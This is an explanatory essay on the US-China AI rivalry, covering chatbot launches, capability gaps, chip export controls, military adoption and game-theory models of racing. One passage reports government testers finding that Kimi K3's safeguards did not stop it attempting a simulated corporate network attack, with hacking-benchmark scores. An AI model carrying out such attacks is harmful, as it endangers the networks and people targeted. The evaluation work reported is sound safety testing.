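# Could global regulation prevent an AI arms race between the United States and China?

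## The argument from chatbot launches to an arms race

In an arms race, rival states each expand a capability with security value because the other does. The usual examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. Since early 2023, journalists, investors and politicians have applied the term to artificial intelligence (AI), especially to competition between the United States and China, whose companies build most of the world's strongest AI models. In a common account, an American company released a chatbot, American and Chinese rivals hurried to respond, and the two countries ended up in an arms race. Some who give this account add that strong global rules could prevent that race.

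### How the claim arose

OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and fear of rivals played a part even in that first launch. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints in full a New York Times column by Kevin Roose, who reported that OpenAI's executives gave their staff two weeks to release a chatbot built on an older model. Some executives worried that a competitor would upstage them before GPT-4, the stronger model they were preparing, was ready.

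Google's managers declared a "code red". On 6 February 2023 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced a chatbot called Bard, at first for selected testers only (Pichai, *An important next step on our AI journey*, 2023). A day later Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine, promised to finish internal testing of its own "Ernie Bot" in March (Reuters, *Baidu to finish testing ChatGPT-style project 'Ernie Bot' in March; shares rally*, 2023). Alibaba, Tencent, NetEase and JD.com announced similar plans that week (Nikkei Asia, *ChatGPT rush kicks US-China AI race into higher gear*).

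Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, presented Ernie Bot in Beijing on 16 March, a day after GPT-4 came out (Zou, 2023). He showed a recorded video instead of a live demonstration, and ordinary users had to wait months for access. Semafor reported that Li admitted the product was imperfect and said Baidu released it because of market demand. He also told the audience that "Ernie is not a tool in the U.S.-China technology competition".

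AI researchers used the phrase "AI arms race" in a 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons, before any of these products existed. It came to be applied to chatbots in January 2023, largely through Dan Ives, a stock analyst at Wedbush, who called Microsoft's planned investment in OpenAI a "smart poker move" in an AI arms race. *There's a brewing 'AI arms race'* (Daniel, 2023) reported the remark on 11 January. Six days later, *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* (Gordon, 2023) applied Ives's phrase to the fight between Washington and Beijing, and Nikkei Asia quoted him on the subject again in February. Three of the early articles thus rely on one analyst, who was recommending Microsoft shares at the time. *The AI Arms Race Is Changing Everything* (Chow and Perrigo, 2023), published in Time, used the phrase in its headline to refer to technology companies.

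Calls for restraint followed within weeks. In *The global AI race* (Social Europe, 15 February 2023), German Bender, chief analyst at the Swedish think-tank Arena, argued that the profit motive was pushing companies into decisions they should postpone, and might even prefer to. He saw a case for stopping or severely restricting some systems until people understand them better, and he hoped that European Union law might set a norm for the world market. But he called this highly uncertain, and he doubted that China would follow European rules, since its home market is large enough for it to develop AI under its own rules.

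The best-known appeal, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), was published on 22 March. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Nine days later, the institute's staff answered objections in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They believed that the companies would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. They also argued that six months was too short for other countries to catch up. The China Project's *ChatGPT and China* reported that April that many observers thought China unlikely to join, and that AI veterans warned an American pause would give it an advantage.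 By September more than 30,000 people had signed the letter, but no leading laboratory had paused.

### The argument in five steps

Put together, the launches and the appeals suggest an argument with five premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Launches provoke launches: a company that sees a rival release a better model hurries its own. Release dates, company statements and inside accounts bear on this, though dates alone show order and not cause.
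2. Rivalry between companies turns into rivalry between states. The evidence lies in government strategies, budgets and trade restrictions, and in the reasons officials give for them.
3. Rivalry between states leads developers and armed forces to skimp on safety, and it raises the risk of war. Formal models of racing, the history of older weapons and current military orders all bear on this.
4. Common rules would take away the reason to hurry. Formal models can test the logic, and past arms control shows how rivals behaved under real agreements.
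5. Such rules are attainable: both governments would accept them, and each could check that the other complied. This depends on technical work on inspection, on existing law, on statements and surveys, and on the diplomatic record.

The conclusion depends on some premises more than others. Common rules might still be worth having if the two governments are racing for reasons unrelated to chatbots, even though the argument's account of how the race began would be wrong. The conclusion fails if rules would not change the incentives, or if nobody could secure agreement on them.

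Events in early 2023 support a modest version of the claim that chatbot launches provoke other launches. ChatGPT seems to have changed release dates more than it started research programmes. *Baidu plans to launch ChatGPT-styble bot ERNIE in March* (Global Times, 2023) reports Baidu's representatives as saying that they might begin outside testing early "to keep up with Google and Microsoft's pace". Yet insiders told the same newspaper that work on the bot could have started in September 2022, before ChatGPT was public. Baidu had introduced the underlying Ernie model in 2019, and Google had unveiled LaMDA, the model behind Bard, two years before Bard.

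OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, so it and Baidu were not competing for the same customers. A Citi analyst told Nikkei Asia that no domestic rival was challenging Baidu in search the way Microsoft was challenging Google. Baidu did have shareholders to impress, and its Hong Kong shares rose 15.3 percent on the day of the February announcement.

### Three kinds of race

Much of the disagreement about premise 2 comes from the word "race", which people use for three different competitions.

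Companies compete for customers and measure their success by revenue and market share. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* points out that the leading firms are not building weapons. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) describes the contest between companies as close to zero-sum, meaning one firm's gain is another's loss, but calls it "misleading" to project that contest onto states.

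States compete for a technological lead. The defence analyst Paul Scharre, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), compares AI with electricity and the combustion engine, technologies that raise output across a whole economy. Such leads can matter a great deal. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialised early, but grew by 7 percent in Russia. Still, the United States and China can both grow richer at once, and there is no finish line. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that discoveries leak through published papers, copying and the hiring of researchers, so a leader that speeds up often speeds up its followers too. They concede that leads in stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography have lasted for decades. The lithography lead is a problem for their argument, because manufacturers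 use the technology to make the most advanced AI chips.

Scholars of war normally use "arms race" to mean a competition between armed forces for weapons. Scharre uses a test from the political scientist Michael Wallace, who in 1979 looked for periods when two rivals' military spending grew abnormally fast at the same time, by more than 10 percent a year against a historical average of 4 to 5 percent. By that standard, Scharre found no AI arms race. One estimate put American military research and development on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and spoke of an "adoption competition", won by the military that learns to use the technology.

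Those figures do not settle whether there is an arms race, because they show AI's share of the defence budget, while Wallace's test concerns growth in spending. The test is also insensitive to AI spending, which is small by military standards. Starting from $5 billion, it would have had to grow about fifteenfold in a single year to raise the whole American defence budget by 10 percent. Most of the money that goes into AI is private, so it does not appear in a defence budget even when armed forces use the result. Scharre replies that private investment mostly does not buy weapons. That is fair, but it leaves open whether governments promote such investment because of each other, which is the relevant question under the broader definition of an arms race.

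The dates count against the idea that rivalry between states grew out of the chatbot launches. The United States imposed sweeping limits on the sale of advanced chips to China on 7 October 2022, almost eight weeks before ChatGPT appeared. Gordon gives China's focus on AI, including its military use, as part of the reason for the limits.

The influence of commercial AI on the military is easier to document, at least on the American side. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum for the US Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth called the spread of AI through warfare a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". He ordered officials to make the newest commercial models available to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. The memorandum is good evidence of how the US government sees its situation, but it does not show that Chinese planners reason in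 the same way or that they are responding to American launches.

### How rivalry could make both sides less safe

The mechanism behind premise 3 is what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind. This can happen even if neither side wants a conflict. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, gave a military example when he asked what the United States should do if its competitors let machines make decisions and the machines turned out to be faster, even if their decisions were bad. If each side automates to keep up, both may end up with forces that act too quickly for anyone to call back. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes AI better than "arms race" does, because a security dilemma can occur without a surge in spending. He also cites the political scientist Charles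 Glaser's caution that arming is sometimes sensible even though the rival will respond, and that restraint would sometimes serve the state better.

Haste can also do harm long before any battle. In his memorandum for the Department of War, Hegseth ranks the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to act as its makers and users intend. This is a direct statement of priorities, but it is not evidence that haste has caused accidents. For that, Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, its developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so although the case shows that haste cuts testing, the haste did not come from a foreign rival.

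Arbel and Tokson suspect that talk of a race itself makes things worse, because it leads each government to see the other's investment as hostile and gives laboratories that would rather not spend on safety an excuse not to. If they are right, a change in domestic policy would solve part of the problem without a treaty.

### What regulators could take hold of

Proposals for common rules refer to frontier models and open-weight models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, as GPT-4 was in March 2023. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Anyone with the hardware can then run and modify the model, and no government can recall copies already in circulation.

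Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train or operate AI. Developers often measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations. It appeals to regulators because it is physical and roughly predicts how powerful a model will be, which is why the institute behind the pause letter proposed it as the threshold. According to The China Project, ChatGPT used 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

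Export controls are national rules that restrict sales abroad. The American controls of October 2022 covered Nvidia's A100 chip and its successor, the H100, and used the speed at which chips pass data to each other as a key criterion. Nvidia soon offered China versions that transferred data more slowly. Such controls hold back one country without its consent, so they are part of the rivalry. An agreement would bind both sides and would need verification, a way for each side to check that the other complies. The pause letter called for a verifiable halt but did not explain who would verify it or how.

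"Global regulation" can mean anything from a telephone line to a ban. The table runs from the least demanding measure to the most demanding.

| Measure | What the two governments would do | What it could achieve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident hotline | Warn each other when an AI system fails or escapes control | Less risk that one side mistakes an accident for an attack |
| Exchange of information | Share the locations of large data centres and news of what the latest models can do | Fewer worst-case guesses about the rival |
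| Shared testing standards | Make developers run the same safety tests, with outside auditors | Less advantage from skipping tests, and perhaps some delay |
| Limits on use | Keep AI out of certain tasks, such as some military decisions | Less risk of escalation, while research goes on |
| Cap on development | Forbid training above a set amount of compute, and inspect for violations | A slower race, or none above the cap |

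Some papers treat the lower measures as steps toward the higher ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, before it is safe. Its plan begins with secure channels between American and Chinese officials, followed by voluntary commitments and trial inspections between the two countries, and then a wider treaty. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a full regime of compute thresholds, restrictions on research and international verification, but for now recommends only the groundwork, such as tracking chips and sharing information. This groundwork would not halt AI development, and a government could accept it while refusing the full regime.

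How far up the table governments would need to go depends on what they want the rules to do. To prevent an arms race, rules would have to take effect before the build-up starts and keep each state from building up because the other does. Slowing a race is a smaller task: the rivals keep competing, but capabilities grow slowly enough for safety work to keep up, an approach known as pacing. Rules could also make a race less dangerous without slowing it. A hotline might prevent a war while both countries train models as fast as they can, and it might even make their leaders more comfortable with the speed. The six-month pause would have slowed development. Bender also wrote under a headline about slowing down, and his "arms race" was between companies. Preventing an arms race between the American and Chinese governments goes well beyond what either appeal asked for in 2023.

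## What releases, spending and capability gaps show about the race

Release dates can test whether one launch provokes another, but only if work a company had already begun is separated from work it did in response. After ChatGPT, Chinese companies mostly hurried out products they already had in development, as Baidu did with Ernie Bot. Since then, two Chinese releases have surprised Americans and led them to react. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

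### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that writes out its working at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recalls panic over the app, turmoil in the stock market and "a very intense week". He attributes the reaction to a coincidence of several factors. DeepSeek's app was free and let users watch the model reason, which was new to most of them. Commentators compared the computing cost of a single DeepSeek model, about $6 million, with the entire budgets of American laboratories. R1 also arrived shortly before several American releases, when the gap looked smallest. Mowshowitz thinks it forced other laboratories to display their models' reasoning and bring some releases forward. He says it was very clear within two weeks that the Americans were still ahead.

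R1 could have moved the launches that followed it by days or weeks, but it cannot be the reason the companies started the work. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of models, lists OpenAI's o3-mini under 31 January 2025, Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI under 17 February, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet under 24 February. No company trains and tests a leading model in the eleven days between R1 and o3-mini, and Epoch dates o3, the larger model in the same series, to 20 December 2024, a month before R1. Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which means months of running even in a very large data centre.

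American officials reacted more slowly. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing centre, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged American ones in performance, cost and security, although downloads had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. A panel of several US agencies later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a register of companies that American exporters may not supply without a licence. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June 2026 that the Trump administration had delayed the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. The delay suggests that the US government does not treat every Chinese advance as a reason to escalate.

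### Moonshot's Kimi K3

K3 followed on 16 July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot promised to publish by 27 July. The company conceded that K3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall, but it came first in the evaluation company Arena's ranking of front-end coding (roughly, building web pages). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American lead "gone", relying largely on Arena's rankings and K3's lower price.

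The next twelve days brought many reactions to K3 but hardly any launches. Google's shares fell 4.4 percent in a day. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticised American regulation and said "This is how you lose the AI race" (ANI, 2026, *Moonshot AI Launches Kimi K3 Model, Rivals US AI*). On 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Fable 5 through "distillation", or training K3 on the stronger model's answers (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). British and American government testers published an assessment the next day. By 28 July people in Silicon Valley were debating whether to ban Chinese open models (Feng, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source models*). The analyst Patrick Moorhead called the whole response an "overreaction" much like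 the one to DeepSeek (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*).

Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5 when K3 appeared. The companies therefore cannot have started those models in response to K3, though it may have influenced when they released them.

K3 probably did not begin as a response to Fable 5. Its training data reportedly end in early 2026 and Fable 5 arrived in June, so Moonshot had probably designed the model and started its main training before anyone outside Anthropic could use Fable. If Kratsios is right, Moonshot then used Fable's answers in the last stages, which means the American launch contributed to the Chinese one by supplying training material rather than through the fear of falling behind that the popular account describes. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude models is clearly part of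 the story but "nothing close to the whole story". An agreement that calmed both governments would not remove the incentive to copy, because copying saves a follower money whether or not anyone feels threatened.

The frequency of releases also makes it hard to tell whether one launch is a reply to another. Between 6 November and 11 December 2025, according to Epoch AI's dates, Moonshot, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek and then OpenAI again all released leading models. At that pace, nearly every launch comes soon after a rival's, so closeness in time is weak evidence that one prompted the other. Altogether, the episodes support the premise for the timing of releases, for features and perhaps for prices, but they give little support to the idea that one country's launches cause the other's research programmes.

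### How far behind are the Chinese models?

A country with a comfortable lead could slow down alone, so the case for regulation depends partly on the size of the gap. Published estimates of the gap for 2026 range from almost nothing to eight months, mostly because people measure it differently.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into a single capability index and measures how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. It finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Because Chinese companies make the strongest open models, this suggests that China's lag has shortened in the past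 year, although the comparison is between open and closed models rather than between countries.

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 seems to contradict this, reporting that the gap "has effectively closed" and that models from the two countries have traded the lead several times since early 2025 (quoted in Business Today, 2026). In March 2026 Anthropic's best model led by just 2.7 percent. That comparison uses Arena scores (Fortune, 2026). On Arena's main leaderboard, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer, and the scores work like chess ratings. A percentage of such a rating means very little, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the leader's score is about 1,500, then 2.7 percent is about 40 points, and by the usual chess formula the leader wins about 56 votes in 100. So visitors can barely tell the two models apart on the questions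 they ask, but the models might still differ greatly on day-long tasks, which few visitors set.

The most informative study of a single model is CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it carried out in April 2026. CAISI (2026) borrowed its method from school examinations. Each model gets an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so a model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. Fitting these numbers to all the results at once puts every model on one scale. V4 came out level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek's own report had put V4 on a par with models only two months old. The individual scores explain how both could be reported honestly:

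| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Contest mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, non-public | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

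On well-known tests, where the leading models score close to full marks, V4 is a few points behind. On harder or unpublished tests, it scores roughly half to three-fifths as high as GPT-5.5. Across the whole suite, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about twelve times as high as V4's. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on the science questions to make sure it was running the model properly. These steps lessen the concern that an American agency might favor American models.

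Estimates of K3's lag vary even more. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that K3 had overturned the belief in a lag of six to eight months, according to a summary of his report in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who spoke of a gap of "weeks". Mowshowitz guesses six months, and at least four. He notes that a preliminary score on Epoch's index puts K3 exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, behind OpenAI and Anthropic but ahead of Google and Meta. He also cites Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who estimates that K3's basic training is about eight months behind.

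The government testers assessed only K3's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model at hacking. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Most security planners would consider K3 more than a few weeks behind. However, K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, and the testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

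Even when analysts agree on the scores, they must choose how to convert a difference into months. Models come out at intervals, so a lagging model rarely matches an earlier leader's score exactly. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous scaling01, describes three methods. Analysts can count from the release of the leading model that scored just above the lagging one, which understates the lag, count from the one just below, which overstates it, or fit smooth lines through both series. Scaling01 prefers the smooth lines. The gap also looks narrowest on the day a Chinese model comes out and grows daily until the next one, which is one reason headlines after a launch tend to suggest a smaller gap than the averages do.

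The best estimate of the American lead in mid-2026 seems to be four to eight months, with K3 toward the short end and hacking toward the long end. That is close enough for American laboratories to feel pursued. It isn't clear that the lead is shrinking, since Mowshowitz is surely right that more progress happens in a month now than in 2023.

### Compute and money

The two sides are much further apart in training compute. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train. That is about 33 times the 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the highest estimate for a Chinese model that year. Epoch labels both numbers speculative. Most leading Chinese models, including R1, are near 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

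Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, used less than a hundredth of Grok 4's compute and came within about two and a half points of it on Epoch's capability index, with overlapping margins of error. Grok 4 was four months older, and xAI may have used its chips inefficiently. Still, the comparison suggests that catching up takes far less compute than getting there first, partly because methods leak and partly because the follower can learn from the leader's outputs. A cap on training compute low enough to restrict frontier American models in 2025 would have left almost every Chinese model unaffected.

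Investment is just as lopsided. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private investment in AI came to $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Private investment alone overstates the American lead, because the Chinese state also funds a good deal of AI, but closing the gap would take an enormous sum of public money. If an arms race requires each side to match the other's build-up, these figures look odd, because the United States is spending at a historic rate while China has so far stayed within reach on much less. *Another 'DeepSeek moment'?* (Liu, 2026) reported that investors wondered after K3 whether the American spending still made sense, though analysts expected demand for compute to keep rising.

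### One race or two

The spending gap partly reflects different aims. *Two Loops* (2026), a research paper for Congress from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes "divergent national strategies" and argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial dominance. The leading American companies keep their best models closed and sell access to them, while most Chinese companies publish theirs so that factories, software firms and foreign governments can run and adapt them. China also installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and, according to Stanford, accounts for 69.7 percent of the world's AI patents.

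Chinese models appeal to users partly because of their price. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, and K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's previous flagship. O'Brien reports that software developers around the world already use GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, because it does nearly as well as the best American models for less money.

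Companies in both countries are trying to build the strongest AI and to spread it, so the race doesn't divide neatly into an American contest over capability and a Chinese one over adoption. American companies want customers as much as their Chinese rivals do, and OpenAI published the weights of a model in August 2025. Among Chinese companies, Alibaba kept Qwen3-Max closed, and Moonshot built K3 to compete with the strongest models. At 2.8 trillion parameters, K3 is too large for almost any business to run on its own machines.

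Many of the same developers are competing both to build the strongest model and to win users. China is months behind on the strongest model but may be level or ahead on users, at least where price matters most. The two contests affect each other, because a cheap open model that is nearly as good as a closed one reduces the income that pays for the next closed model. A limit on training runs would address the race to build the strongest model but do almost nothing about the competition for users. A ban on Chinese open models would shield American companies from some of that competition without slowing anyone's development of stronger models.

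### Export controls, 2022 to 2026

Chip policy is the clearest case of a government acting because of a rival's AI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022 and has revised the restrictions almost every year. In October 2023 officials closed loopholes and widened the range of chips and chipmaking tools covered, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. On 13 January 2025, a week before R1's release, the outgoing Biden administration issued its "AI diffusion" rule, which required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world and also covered the weights of closed models trained on more than 10^26 operations (Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*).

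In May 2025, however, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it began reviewing sales of two powerful chips to China, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, case by case instead of presuming refusal (Introl, *BIS Export Policy Shift*). It tightened controls again on 31 May, when BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, issued guidance on advanced chips (BIS, 2026). The law firm Hogan Lovells reads the guidance as confirming that exporters need a licence to supply any company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company is located. Data centres that had received chips without a licence could keep using them for the time being.

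The newest rule, which the Commerce Department issued on 16 November 2026, covers rented computing. Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips had been renting them in data centres abroad. Those data centres must now identify the users behind their Chinese customers, and chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are subject to extra licensing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI technology* (2026). Trump left for Asia the day the rule was issued, expecting to meet President Xi Jinping for the third time that year. He suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed action against a company suspected of diverting chips, to avoid a "blow up" with China.

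Policy tightened, loosened and tightened again over four years, which doesn't look like a steady response to Chinese capabilities. The strictest rule preceded R1, and the main relaxations came after it. Trade talks and Nvidia's sales evidently influenced the decisions too.

Chinese AI has stayed fairly close to the frontier under the chip controls, with an average lag of seven months and estimates for 2026 no higher than about eight. But no one can observe how Chinese models would have developed with free access to chips, and the low training compute of most of them suggests that the shortage is real. Mowshowitz argues that DeepSeek released R1 at a lucky moment, when training a model to reason still took little compute, and that its lack of compute would hurt it more later.

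K3 could support either side of this argument. Kratsios said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which Chinese firms may not buy, and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026) in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*. If Kratsios is right, the controls leaked badly, but China's best model still depended on American hardware. If he is wrong, K3 is evidence that the controls matter less than their supporters think. Neither Moonshot nor Washington has published how much compute the company used or whose it was.

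The controls have also had a more visible effect. O'Brien writes that they spurred China to build its own technology and intensified the rivalry. In the week of K3's launch, the Chinese company Huawei was showing a new AI computing system in Shanghai. Washington restricts chips to protect its own security, but this makes China's supply less secure, so Beijing builds an industry that no foreign government can shut down. This security dilemma is better evidence of a race between states than a chatbot launch is.

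### Armed forces and chatbot technology

The armed forces of both countries have adopted language models, the technology behind chatbots, though the evidence is much stronger for the United States. In July 2025, six months before Hegseth's order on commercial models, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some at People's Liberation Army institutes, had adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, to build a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms forbade military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them.

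A research paper is far from a system that troops rely on, so ChatBIT shows little more than interest. But it does show how commercial releases can help military programmes without any government planning it. An American company's release gave Chinese military researchers a free starting point, just as Fable may have given Moonshot one.

Some of the people who urge armed forces to adopt new technology quickly also sell to them. In July 2023 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI contractor Scale AI, told a congressional committee that wars are won by the country that "most rapidly and effectively" integrates new technology into warfare. His remark appears in a timeline whose compilers doubt the race narrative.

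### Is the race a story told to ward off regulation?

The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race* collects public statements from November 2017 to September 2023. The institute, an American research group critical of large technology companies, argues that business and security figures increasingly use the race to resist rules on competition, privacy and algorithms. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing included the line that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". A year later Sheryl Sandberg, his deputy, said that China would not break up its own tech giants. In September 2021 twelve former security officials warned that antitrust bills would help China, and Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations that large technology companies backed or funded.

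In an accompanying essay, AI Now Institute adds that the premise of these warnings was partly false. While American executives described China as a place without rules, Beijing was passing data protection laws and pursuing antitrust cases against Alibaba and Tencent. People have continued to cite China when arguing against regulation, even after the timeline in those warnings passed. Sacks responded to K3 by complaining about regulation, and Mowshowitz, who is not an ally of AI Now, says that people who proclaim China has caught up often want to argue against all AI rules.

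Defenders of the race account can reply that a claim may be both convenient and true. Companies would cite Chinese competition whether it was strong or weak, so their citing it isn't evidence either way. The capability measurements, which come from people who aren't fighting antitrust cases, suggest that the competition is fairly strong. AI Now's timeline also can't show how common or influential the China argument is. It collects statements that invoke China, but nobody has counted how often the same people argued against regulation on other grounds, or how often lawmakers ignored them.

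The rivalry has produced regulation as well as deflecting it, which counts against the critique that the story of a race serves only to protect American AI companies from their government. Export controls cost Nvidia, one of the most valuable American companies, sales in a huge market. In June 2026, with Chinese models close behind, the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models (The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3*, 2026).

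The strongest version of AI Now's case is the narrower one, that talk of a race has been useful to companies that wanted to avoid domestic rules, and that some of what they said about China was wrong. Although this doesn't show that the rivalry is imaginary, it is a good reason to ask for evidence whenever someone says a particular safety rule would let China win.

### Motive

Whether this build-up is an arms race depends on each side's reasons, which dates, scores and budgets do not show. K3 appeared the day before Xi opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, and O'Brien thinks this was probably no coincidence. Within days Moonshot was telling investors that it planned to list its shares in Hong Kong. The launch came five or six weeks after Fable. A wish to please the government, impress investors or catch up with Anthropic would explain the timing, and Moonshot may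 have had all three motives.

The American build-up, too, may reflect competition among domestic companies rather than a race with China. The competitor that OpenAI's executives feared in 2022 could as easily have been in California as in Beijing. Companies that compete this hard with their neighbours might spend just as much if China had no AI industry. Public records also omit the models that laboratories keep to themselves and most of what armed forces buy in secret, where a response to the rival state would be most likely to show.

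No one can tell whether the United States or China is building AI because of the other without seeing what each does when the other stops, and neither has stopped since 2022.

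## Formal models of why rival states race

Because there has been no pause to observe, researchers use game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. They assign each side a payoff for every outcome and look for stable combinations of choices, in which neither side could do better by changing only its own choice. Researchers can use these models to work out what follows if Washington and Beijing want particular things, and therefore which beliefs the case for common rules depends on, but not to find out what either government wants.

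### Two games

People who think nobody can stop the AI race usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. In this game, each side does better by racing, whatever the other side does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this structure in the common argument that if "we" don't build powerful AI, "they" will, which would be worse.

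In the trust game, or stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag if they work together, and either can catch a hare alone, but a hunter who goes for the stag without help catches nothing. Each does best to hunt the stag if the other does, and to settle for a hare if not.

The same rivalry can be either game, depending on how bad a catastrophe would be. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that states A and B each choose to race or to show restraint. Winning is worth 1 and losing 0, and mutual restraint gives each side 0.5. A state that races alone wins, and if both race, each has an even chance. Any racing, by one side or both, brings a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the prize and costs both sides C. If a catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good, C is 1 and the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

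| C = 1 | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.15, 0.70 |
| A races | 0.70, −0.15 | 0.275, 0.275 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 from racing and 0.50 from restraint. If B races, A gets 0.275 from racing and −0.15 from restraint. Racing is better either way. B faces the same choice, so both end up with 0.275 when they could have had 0.50. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If C is 4 instead, the game changes:

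| C = 4 | B restrains | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A restrains | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.60, 0.25 |
| A races | 0.25, −0.60 | −0.175, −0.175 |

Racing against a restrained rival now gives A a payoff of only 0.25. The general formula for this payoff is 0.85 − 0.15C, so restraint is better once C exceeds about 2.33. If the rival races, A's payoff from racing is 0.425 higher than from restraint at every value of C, because A faces the danger either way. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable when C is above the threshold.

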